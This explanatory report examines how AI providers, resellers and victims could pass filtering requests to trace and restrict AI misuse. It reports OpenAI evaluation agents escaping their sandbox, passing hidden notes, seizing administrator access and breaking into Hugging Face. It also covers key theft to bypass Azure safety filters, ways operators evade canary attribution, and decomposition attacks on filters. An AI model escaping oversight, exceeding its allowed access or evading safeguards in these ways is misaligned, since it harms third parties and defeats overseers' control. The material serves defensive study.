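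The block on an individual code is also permanent for now, since OpenAI states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". An application that believes OpenAI has blocked an honest customer could presumably give that customer a new code, but OpenAI asks applications to prevent this. OpenAI would not be able to tell an honest customer with a new code from an abuser evading a block.

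Microsoft monitors its hosted OpenAI models at the level of the resource, meaning the service a customer has set up on Azure. Microsoft also describes a separate feature that ranks an application's users by how abusive they seem, if the customer sends a code for each user. That ranking could help the customer find who is abusing its application.

### What resellers pass on

A reseller adds another company between the user and the model, where the user's identity can be lost. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models through one API, combines the ID an application assigns to a user with other information and sends the result, never the original ID, to the company that serves the model. If the application supplies no ID, all its users share one identity, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the whole account.

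When OpenAI flags one of these identities, it doesn't know which application or person is behind it. OpenRouter should be able to trace the identity to a customer's account, and the customer can trace the original code to a user. Each company that is willing to check its own records can narrow the description a little further, much as pushback's routers did.

OpenRouter also lets organisations register their users and mark some of them as inactive. OpenRouter notes that marking a user as inactive does not block their requests, so the application still has to do that itself.

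Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, an application can set one code per user, and Vercel puts it in the field the model's provider expects. Vercel passes the code to OpenAI's models even when Azure or Bedrock hosts them, and to Anthropic's models on Bedrock and Google Cloud. If the first provider is unavailable and Vercel sends the request to another, it includes the code.

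This could help developers that want to warn one another but can't match each other's account names. If Anthropic and OpenAI served the same person through the same application on Vercel, they would have the same code for that person and could compare codes without exchanging names. This wouldn't help against an abuser who reached each developer through a different application.

A code may also reach a company that makes little use of it. AWS receives Vercel's codes with requests for models on Bedrock, but AWS describes enforcement against the customer's account and does not mention blocking individual users of the customer's application.

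### What resellers' contracts say

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, last updated in August 2026, come close to a standing agreement to honour filtering requests. OpenRouter may suspend a customer's access to a model if it reasonably believes that the customer, or one of the customer's users, has broken the developer's rules. It may also suspend access if the model's provider has "required or requested" it. The contract doesn't require the provider to supply evidence.

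OpenRouter would often have little evidence of its own. Unless a customer has opted into prompt logging, OpenRouter does not store prompts after categorizing them for its usage statistics. It may screen them for known child abuse images and malware. But if a developer complained about phishing emails from last week, OpenRouter might have no copy of the prompts to check.

OpenRouter's contract leaves a suspended customer to settle the matter with the model's provider. That could be awkward, since the provider may know the customer only as a hashed identity. OpenRouter promises to make reasonable efforts to give advance notice but doesn't guarantee it. Its *Enterprise Access Agreement* makes similar arrangements for large customers and mentions both violations detected by OpenRouter and those reported by the model's provider.

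To limit the number of intermediaries, OpenRouter's terms also bar customers from reselling access to its API, though they may build the service into their own products. Customers may not use a model from countries where its developer refuses to offer it. OpenRouter tries to tell the provider which country each request came from, but admits that the location may be wrong.

Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide* sets out a procedure for companies that resell its online services. When Microsoft suspects that a reseller's customer has broken its rules, it notifies the reseller and either asks it to act or reports what Microsoft has already done. Microsoft can suspend the service immediately if necessary. The guide covers online services in general, not AI models in particular, but the procedure has the two elements that pushback needed between companies: a request to the neighbour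 closer to the source, and a fallback if that neighbour does nothing. Microsoft can insist on the procedure because resellers accept the rules in their contracts.

### Resellers that hide their customers

These arrangements depend on the reseller wanting to keep its suppliers' approval. In 2026, Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, investigated several unofficial services that sell cheap access to well-known models. One service, Poison Claude, said on its website that it pooled AWS accounts with free introductory credit and passed each customer's prompts through one of them. Customers paid in cryptocurrency, at 5–15% of the official price for pay-as-you-go use. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users.

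Poison Claude, like the proxy services behind the distillation campaigns, can switch to another account if AWS suspends one, so an abuser may not notice the suspension. Its operator knows which customer sent each prompt but has no reason to tell AWS.

Okta reported its findings to four companies. It told Anthropic about the services, and it told AWS and Google Cloud that a second service, Ecomagent, and others like it seemed to be abusing the two companies' free credit for start-ups. It also contacted Cloudflare, which carried the traffic for Poison Claude's website and concealed where the site was hosted. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site but, as of July 16, had declined to act on a second address the service used. Okta does not report what the other three companies did.

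Okta was like a stranger making a filtering request. It could describe the services in detail, but it was not the victim and had no routing table or supply contract to show that it was entitled to ask. Cloudflare's split decision shows how much the outcome of such a request depends on the recipient's judgement.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft says another group, which it calls Storm-2139, used stolen customer keys instead of its own accounts to get into Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service. According to the company, the group also altered what the service could do and resold access to it.

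Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone was using paying customers' API keys to generate content that broke its rules, Paganini (2025) reports. The output included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The group behind this had collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and used its own software to relay requests to Azure and get around the safety filters.

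The scheme also involved other cloud companies. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) reports that Microsoft traced one end of the connection to an address at AWS. In a later version of its complaint, Microsoft alleged that one defendant's copy of the relay software worked with Google's cloud and with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Blocking the group on Azure alone would therefore have left it another cloud to use.

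Microsoft strengthened the safeguards on its service, then filed suit on December 19, 2024, in the Eastern District of Virginia against ten people it could not yet name. It accused them of breaking computer fraud, copyright and racketeering laws. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), these orders allowed the company to seize a website central to the operation. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reports that Microsoft also had a GitHub repository taken offline.

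How Microsoft stopped each part of the operation depended on who controlled it. Microsoft runs Azure, so it could change the safeguards there, and it owns GitHub. For the website, it relied on a court order, which binds the recipient, unlike a pushback request. An order also takes much longer. About five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit, whereas pushback's routers were meant to respond within seconds.

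After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, according to The Record. A quiet block, unlike the seizure, would probably not have provoked this reaction. In February, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, and was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

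The group's requests reached Azure as if they had come from the owners of the stolen keys. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that some of these owners were companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Resource-level monitoring would point to the company that owned the key, not to the thief. If Microsoft suspended that company's access, it would stop both the thief and the company's own programs. A safety identifier would not reliably separate their requests either, because whoever holds the key can attach any identifier to a request, or none.

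Emailing the customer works better here than in most cases of abuse, because the customer wants the thief gone as much as Microsoft does. The customer can revoke the stolen key and issue a new one, which OpenAI also advises its own customers to do promptly. This stops the thief from using the key and lets the customer keep its account, but every program that used the old key stops working until the customer updates it.

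## The Hugging Face intrusion and the search for the responsible AI provider

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not know whose model they ran on, whereas Okta had known which companies to contact about the resellers it found. OpenAI was running the agents but did not know that they had attacked another company. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in touch about the intrusion before either realised that OpenAI was responsible.

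The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the tasks. They got into other organisations' systems by combining leaked passwords and access keys with previously unknown software flaws.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted to fetch packages for them. In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, and by May 26 some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the notes.

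On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing machines in its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and put it out of service. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control, so they took the program offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again.

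Stopping the June 27 run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents lost their foothold in the July 5 shutdown anyway and soon found another way out. OpenAI had a better opportunity to prevent the attack during the pause after that shutdown. If the company had kept the evaluations off until it understood what the agents were telling one another, the agents could not have launched the attack that week. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the importance of the message board.

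OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

### The route to Hugging Face

A customer of the hosting company Modal was running an application for CyberGym, another set of hacking tasks, and had left it open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI's agents ran their first command there at 08:30 UTC on July 9 and had full control of the customer's sandbox by that evening. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face later revised its account to make the same point.

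The agents used the sandbox as a base and passed data through ordinary web services, such as sites for sharing text and taking screenshots of web pages. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents accessed four accounts, each on a different service, with credentials they had found in public. They used one account as a relay and staging area, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

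On July 11, the agents obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC and ran their first command there at 16:07. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions largely from logs it recovered from the sandbox on Modal. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the hacking tasks.

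### Two investigations of one incident

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Agents attack, reaching production servers on July 11 | Runs the evaluations, unaware of the attack |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its research systems and starts stopping the runs |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Finds the credentials and links the two incidents |
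| 21 | | Discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the unknown model was a hosted one with bypassed safeguards or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but could not name an AI provider.

OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. The technical report dates this contact to July 17. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison puts the contact and Hugging Face's disclosure in a single entry, which may explain the difference.

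The alert on July 19 concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time. The next day, its responders examined files from a storage account that the agents had taken over at an outside service. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the July intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

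That server name might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name or whether an outsider could have recognised it as OpenAI's.

In its statement of July 21, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity in OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face only through the exchange about credentials. METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, mostly for the period from July 7 to 13. They did not review OpenAI's investigation, so the account of what its responders knew and when comes from OpenAI itself.

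### What a request could have stopped

Several organisations could have blocked part of the agents' route. Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents themselves.

| Who could have acted | What a request could have named | What a block could have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Modal or its customer | One sandbox | Removed the agents' main base outside OpenAI |
| The storage service | One account with a leaked credential | Removed a place to keep stolen data and tools |
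| The other web services | Particular pages or requests | Closed one of many relays |
| Hugging Face | Leaked user tokens and hostile datasets | Slowed or stopped the attack on its servers |
| OpenAI | The evaluation run | Stopped the agents |

A request for Modal to shut down the sandbox at a specific address, or make the customer add a login, would have been simple to write and carry out. The collateral damage would have been limited to users of that CyberGym application.

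Hugging Face had little to report in the first two days. The agents tested stolen Hugging Face tokens on July 10, but those tests could easily have passed for ordinary logins. The agents uploaded the first hostile dataset early on July 11. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recovered actions on July 9 and 1,135 on July 10, so about 28% of the recovered actions came before the upload. Even if Hugging Face had recognised the dataset as hostile at once and Modal had acted immediately, a block could have prevented at most the other 72%.

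The real figure would probably have been lower, because the agents had other routes. On July 12, for example, they downloaded the same private CyberGym file twice, once through the sandbox on Modal and once through Artifactory. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes the company as saying that the agent "switched channels when they were blocked". The number of actions is also a crude measure of harm, since most of the actions failed.

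The smaller web services saw even less. In one case, agents put a web page, including a program, into a very long web address and had a screenshot service open it. The program fetched data from elsewhere, and the agents read the result in the screenshot. The service had no obvious way to know that Hugging Face was the victim. Blocking all very long addresses might have turned away honest customers, and the agents could have tried another service.

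The storage account belonged to someone whose credential had leaked. As in the Storm-2139 case, replacing the credential would have shut out the intruders without cutting off the owner.

Hugging Face could have acted on a warning about leaked tokens without knowing about an attack. On July 10, an agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Anyone who noticed them earlier could have told the company, which could have cancelled them and issued new ones to their owners. That would have closed an easy way in for the agents, though they might have found others.

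A short request to OpenAI could have given the times of the attack, listed a few stolen credentials and file names, and asked OpenAI to search its current runs for them. A request sent on July 16 would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but the evaluations were still running. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster at OpenAI and read 956 secrets, including credentials for security tools. The request could have prevented that, so OpenAI itself had the most to gain from it.

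The warning would also have had to reach the right team, because the agents belonged to OpenAI's research staff, not to a customer. An abuse team that searched only customer accounts would probably have found nothing and told Hugging Face so.

AI providers' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused to process many of the recorded commands. The providers' filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out, so Hugging Face's requests were what pushback calls poor traffic. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, which it ran on its own machines.

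### Longer delays in two other cases

Seven days passed between the last recorded action against Hugging Face and the discovery that OpenAI was responsible. In two other incidents in 2026, the people affected took much longer to learn what had happened. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

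Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could compare that report with its own findings. The police, by contrast, had little reason to look for an AI company, because the false tip looked like any other. In such cases the provider has to give the warning, and it can do so only after noticing what its agent did.

### Planting a signal in the provider's logs

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection because the same credentials happened to appear in both companies' records. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a match deliberately. An investigator places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read. When the agent passes that content to its model, the provider logs the canary with the account that sent it. The provider can then search its logs for the canary to find the account.

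Routers using Pushback could trace a flood upstream link by link. An agent's provider is not on the path between the agent and its victim, so the canary has to connect the attack to the provider.

Chocron and colleagues call the problem agent attribution, which means determining who is responsible for deploying an agent from an observed interaction. Other methods do not identify who is responsible. A network address usually leads only to a hosting company, as happened with the sandbox on Modal. An account on the platform where the agent does harm may be disposable. Police can order a provider to disclose customer records, but they first need to know which provider to approach and roughly which session to ask about.

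The proposal involves five parties: the agent, its operator, the provider of its model, the victim and an authority. The authority may be a law enforcement agency or a company that has registered with the provider in advance. Victims report to the authority, and only the authority may ask for a search. The procedure has four steps:

1. The authority plants one or more canaries and records when the agent receives them.
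2. It sends a request to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches its logs from around that time.
4. A provider that finds a match either deals with the account itself or gives the account's details to the authority, if the law allows.

At the last step, the provider could warn the operator, slow the agent down or suspend the account. A warning may be enough for an honest operator, such as the one with the misconfigured price-monitoring agent.

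The scheme assumes that the provider keeps at least temporary logs, searches them honestly and doesn't tip off the operator. It doesn't assume that the operator is honest, and the operator may put a program between the agent and the model to rewrite or delete suspicious content.

The authority also needs a way to reach the agent. If the agent is a scammer's chatbot, the authority can reply to it. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave canaries there, with an alarm that records when the agent reads them. This is easiest when the agent keeps returning to the same person or website, and harder when it only favours a certain kind of target.

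### Choosing signals and counting matches

If the operator isn't trying to hide, one random string is enough. The agent passes it to the model unchanged, and the provider looks for an exact match.

A cautious operator could have another model paraphrase everything the agent reads, which would probably destroy the string. The authority therefore uses information that the agent needs for its task. For instance, a hacking agent has to know the names of the files it is exploring, so removing a distinctive file name would hinder it. Other canaries depend on meaning rather than exact wording. In a conversation with a scammer, they might be a manner of speaking or a topic that the supposed victim keeps returning to. The provider needs a trained classifier to recognise these.

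Any one such trait will also occur in innocent conversations, so the authority plants several at once, picking k at random from a list of n. The provider counts a session as a match if it detects at least m of the k. Raising m reduces false matches, but the operator can then escape detection by removing fewer traits.

Suppose the operator knows the full list but not which signals the authority has picked, and always removes the same s signals. If the provider detects every signal that remains, the operator's chance of escaping is

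P(escape) = Σ C(s, i) × C(n − s, k − i) / C(n, k)

The sum is over i, the number of planted signals removed, from k − m + 1 to the smaller of k and s. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a list has 28 signals, seven planted, and a match requires five. The operator escapes if at least three of the planted signals are removed. The chance of escape is 22% if a quarter of the list is removed and 81% if half is removed. Lowering the threshold to three cuts the chance to 19% when half the list is removed, but it would also match more innocent sessions.

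Chocron and colleagues argue that broad removal hinders the agent by taking away information it needs. How much it hinders the agent depends on the task, so they measured the effect.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. For communication agents, they used a model to generate chats and forum threads for 42 scenarios, half of them malicious. For web agents, they planted canaries in 10,000 pages from a public web archive. For hacking agents, they built 15 small websites, each with a security flaw and hidden text that the agent had to find.

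In the conversations, the provider's search found almost every random string that reached the model unchanged, with almost no false matches. After another model paraphrased the messages, only about 21% of the strings survived. Reference codes that fitted naturally into the conversation survived no more often, even though the paraphrasing model was instructed to leave such codes unchanged.

Signals based on meaning survived much better. The table shows how often the search found a session in which the authority had planted them.

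| Setting | Signals needed for a match | Found without rewriting | Found after rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | About 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking tasks | 5 of 7 | 100% | 97% | About 4% |

The rewriting model in the hacking test did not know the list of possible signals. When it had the list and tried to change each signal into something else, the detection rate fell to 84%. A similar attack on conversations reduced detection more. In that test, the authority planted nine signals in each of 180,000 conversations and left another 180,000 unmarked. After the attack, the search still found 92% of the marked conversations if two signals were enough for a match, but only 47% if it needed four.

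The strongest evidence that evasion makes the agent less effective comes from a test in which the authority hid random codes in the hacking websites. A filter that searched for such codes cut the agent's success rate from 51% to 9%, but 77% of the codes in file names and 70% of those in visible identifiers still got past it.

The results for meaning-based signals are less clear. With five planted signals, agents solved 21% of the tasks without rewriting and 25% when the rewriting model knew the list. Chocron and colleagues attribute this to small samples, with only 28 sessions in that case. The hacking tests therefore do not reliably show that evading these signals makes agents solve fewer tasks. Chocron and colleagues also chose the detector's sensitivity for these tests after seeing how different settings performed, so the rates may look slightly better than they would in a fresh test.

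Even a low rate of false matches can produce many innocent suspects. If a provider has 100,000 active sessions in the search period, a 1% rate means about 1,000 false matches alongside the real one. Finding no false matches in 7,000 web pages is more encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 2,300, which would give around 40. Chocron and colleagues recommend that the provider rank the matches by strength and have staff review the strongest, rather than let the system suspend accounts automatically. An authority that is still in contact with the agent could also plant a second set of signals and keep only the sessions that match both times.

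The search itself looks practical, at least for exact strings. In tests with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching tokens, the numbered pieces of text that models process, was about twice as fast as searching ordinary characters. Providers already store prompts as tokens and can divide the work among many machines. Because the search covers only a short period, the time it takes depends on how busy the service was then, not on how many years of logs the provider holds. A real provider may have far more than 13,000 sessions in that period.

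### Would it have worked in July?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to their test, so a file that seemed to contain ExploitGym solutions would have been a good place for a canary. A random string might have been enough, since the agents weren't known to filter what they read. They might also have copied the string to their message board, where other agents would have read it. That would have produced several matches, all pointing to OpenAI.

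Hugging Face would have had to detect the intrusion while the agents were still reading its files and find a registered authority to make the request. The authority could have sent the same request to every participating provider, so Hugging Face wouldn't have needed to guess which one was responsible. If OpenAI had not taken part, every other provider would have searched and found nothing, and the result would have looked much the same as if the attack had come from a self-hosted model.

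OpenAI kept records of its agents' work and later reviewed their reasoning and outputs at length. But Chocron and colleagues designed the search to run on logs of API calls, each tied to a customer's account. For the July attack, OpenAI would have had to search its internal research runs as well.

The search period would also have needed care. When Hugging Face sent its attack records to commercial models for analysis, any canary in those records would have entered the providers' logs under Hugging Face's account. A search covering those days might have wrongly identified Hugging Face as the attacker.

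Logs are harder to find when the agent uses a model through a cloud platform or a reseller. The authority would have to ask the company that hosts the model, which is not always the developer, and some hosts and resellers keep few prompts or none. A match might lead only to a reseller's account or to the owner of a stolen key.

The method doesn't work against an operator who runs a model on private machines. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that even sophisticated attackers often depend on hosted models for their abilities. But Hugging Face's investigation shows that attackers have an alternative to hosted models. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and an attacker could run the same model just as privately.

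## What a filtering request about AI misuse would have to say

A canary search could lead an investigator to the right provider, and the provider to the right account. It doesn't determine how much one company should ask another to restrict that account, or for how long. Network operators have had message formats for such details since the pushback draft of 2001, but no published proposal seems to adapt pushback, DOTS or a similar protocol to AI misuse.

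The nearest thing is a policy memo about the July intrusion, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, in which Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien urge policymakers to promote a common standard for security alerts about AI agents, so that reports are clearer and easier to act on. They also recommend persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" through which the major model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt attacking agents. Such an identifier could serve as a signature. An attacker's agent is unlikely to carry one voluntarily, but a power company could turn away agents without one. The memo doesn't specify what an alert should contain.

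### Pushback's fields, adapted

The right-hand column below is therefore invented for illustration, not a published standard. It adapts the fields in Floyd and colleagues' draft to a request sent up the prompt path, from an AI developer towards the user.

| Field | Pushback | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Destination addresses, source addresses or both | An account, key or user code, with a type of request and a period |
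| Limit | Bytes per second | Matching requests per day, with zero for a complete block |
| Expiry | Time until the limit lapses | Date on which normal service returns unless the sender renews the request |
| Maximum depth | How many routers the request may pass through | How many companies may receive the request |
| Status report | Traffic arriving before the limit | Number of matching requests, and what the recipient did |
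| Cancellation | Ends the limit early | Ends the restriction early and, if the flag was wrong, withdraws it |

Cancellation is more complicated for accounts than for packets. A router that receives a CANCEL message only has to stop dropping traffic. A company may already have closed an account or marked a customer as suspicious in its records, and it would have to undo that too. The cancellation also has to reach every company that received the original request. Pushback handles this by identifying each request throughout the network with the congested router's address and a number that router chooses for the request.

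In pushback, maximum depth controls how far the filtering spreads. Among AI companies, it would also control how many of them learn that someone suspects a particular customer.

Status reports raise a commercial problem. The draft lets the congested router ask for either a single total or a list of upstream routers with a figure for each, which can help trace the attack. A reseller might be willing to give a developer the total, but a list would show the developer who the reseller's customers are, and the developer might want to sell to them directly.

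An AI request also needs two fields that pushback's format lacks, one for the kind of misuse and one for the evidence.

### A phishing operation behind a reseller

Suppose a developer's software flags 6,000 requests in one day for emails that imitate a bank's password notices. All of them came through the same reseller and carry the same user code. The code covers a whole application, because the application doesn't identify its individual users to the reseller. That code appears on 20,000 requests a day, so blocking it would also stop 14,000 requests unrelated to the bank.

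The developer sends the reseller a filtering request and still refuses the phishing requests it can recognise, much as a congested router keeps its own limit in place. The reseller traces the code to an application for writing marketing emails and sends a second request to that application.

| Field | Developer to reseller | Reseller to application |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 118, from the developer | 118, from the developer |
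| Signature | One user code; emails imitating the bank's notices | The accounts that sent 6,000 listed requests |
| Limit | 900 matching emails a day | 900 matching emails a day |
| Expiry | Seven days | The same date |
| Maximum depth | Two companies | Two companies, of which this is the second |
| Reason | Suspected phishing | Suspected phishing, flagged by the developer |
| Status report | Daily | Daily |

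The reseller has narrowed the signature. It keeps no prompts, but it keeps the time and number of each request, and the application can look those up in its own records. The requests came from three accounts, which sent 4,800, 900 and 300 of the emails.

It isn't yet clear which of the three accounts are dishonest, so the application divides the limit as a pushback router would, allowing each account 300 matching emails a day. This blocks 94% of the largest sender's emails and none of the smallest sender's.

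The application's staff then look at the accounts. The two larger ones opened on the same afternoon and share a payment card. The third belongs to a firm that trains its clients' employees by sending them imitation phishing emails, at the clients' request. The application closes the first two accounts and lifts the limit on the third.

The next day, the application reports that it received 300 matching requests, closed two accounts and cleared one. The reseller passes this on to the developer, which can now cancel the filtering request. The developer could have seen the drop from 6,000 to 300 in its own logs, but without the report it wouldn't have known why the last 300 were still arriving and might have blocked the code to stop them. The application should give the training firm a separate user code so that the same emails don't set off another flag.

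### Misuse has no drop rate

A router's drop rate can show that it is congested, but the developer in the example had to judge what the emails were for. The training firm's emails were just as deceptive as the criminals', and nothing on the developer's equipment could have shown that the firm's purpose was different.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a partial way around this. They look at what a user has obtained from the model and ignore the stated reason, which anyone can make up. In their phishing test, the requests presented the work as ordinary tasks such as moving a website, but the results included a fake login page and an email that linked to it. A list of what the user obtained gives the recipient of a filtering request something definite to check. The recipient couldn't have used such a list to clear the training firm, which needs the same products as a criminal.

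Companies might also disagree about whether a refused request counts as misuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors, which are programs that read an agent's conversation and flag harm. In some of the test conversations, the agent refused just before it would have taken its first harmful step. With most of the models tried, the monitors flagged 28–48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might still reasonably want to know about the attempt, so a filtering request should state whether it concerns attempts or completed work.

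### Evidence that the recipient can't read

Every router can read a packet's destination address, but the evidence for flagging AI misuse is often the text of a user's prompts. The developer may have promised its customers not to share that text, and the reseller may not have kept a copy.

The request in the example avoided the difficulty by giving request numbers instead of text. That works only while each company still has a record of the same exchange. The numbers would be useless to a second developer that had served the phishers separately.

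Magnet's records would be easier to pass between strangers. For each user, the system records yes or no for each known component of an attack. A developer could report that an account had obtained a fake login page and an email linking to it, without sending the page, the email or the name of the bank. The recipient would still have to trust the summary or look for similar items in its own logs.

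### Misuse by volume and misuse by a single answer

In the example, the temporary limit cut the two criminal accounts' combined output from 5,700 phishing emails a day to 600. The harm from mass phishing grows roughly with the number of messages, so a cap reduces it even before anyone has identified the culprit. A cap works similarly against distillation, because a student model needs a great many of the teacher's answers.

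A cap does little when one answer, or a handful, is enough to do the harm. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give a formula for a task that needs several answers from a service. If the task has n parts, the service lets each request through with probability r, and the attacker can try each part R times, the chance of collecting every part is

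[1 − (1 − r)^R]^n

Suppose a limiter refuses nine requests in ten at random, and a dangerous task has five parts. With one try per part, the attacker's chance of success is 1 in 100,000. With ten tries per part it is 12%, and with fifty it is 97%. By contrast, a daily cap of 300 emails limits a phisher to 300 a day, no matter how many times they retry.

For this second kind of misuse, the limit should be zero, which rules out the gentle limits that pushback's designers preferred. Automatic expiry is also riskier, because a block that lapses after a week gives the attacker another chance to get the one missing answer.

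The request also has to arrive before the answer does, which depends on how early a monitor notices the harm. Pramod and colleagues measured this with about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. In some, the user split a harmful goal into requests that looked innocent. In others, a tool's output contained a hostile instruction. They counted a monitor's first flag as well timed only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the agent completed the goal.

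In one of the conversations, which involves phishing, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email. It then collects the passwords that come back and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would come too early to justify interrupting the agent, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had already been sent.

Most of the monitors were good at telling harmful conversations from innocent ones when the user had divided up the goal. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action scored 0.95, but its first flag was well timed in only 43% of the harmful conversations. Monitors of this type ranged from 33% to 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often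 on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the monitors perform. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10% of innocent conversations and chose the best alarm threshold using the same conversations they scored. Setting the threshold on separate data lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average for the main model they used. An early flag matters more once it can trigger a filtering request, because several companies may then restrict a customer who hasn't yet done anything harmful.

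### Misuse spread over sessions

A pushback router has trouble with a flood from many machines that each send little traffic. The AI counterpart is a harmful task that someone splits into questions that look harmless on their own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much splitting a task this way helps an attacker and how well a provider can detect it.

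Researchers had a model write multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Fifty questions passed, about 1% of the total. A weak model without safeguards then split each question into parts, sent the parts to a stronger model, and used the replies to work out an answer.

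When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it refused almost all of them and answered 1.3% correctly. Splitting the questions raised its score to 50.6%, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 3% to 46%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the attack helped a good deal but was far from reliable.

A filter that judged each part separately had an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of prompts. For each user, they kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of as many as 400 and had a model read them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. An attacker who mixed in enough harmless prompts could still increase false alarms.

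Isak and Dressman found a similar weakness in agents. In 1,080 runs, they tried to get nine models to help with phishing or making an incendiary device. They counted a run as successful if the results met at least half the items on a checklist.

| How the attacker delivered the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7% |
| In steps within one conversation | 26% |
| In steps across separate sessions | 37.4% |

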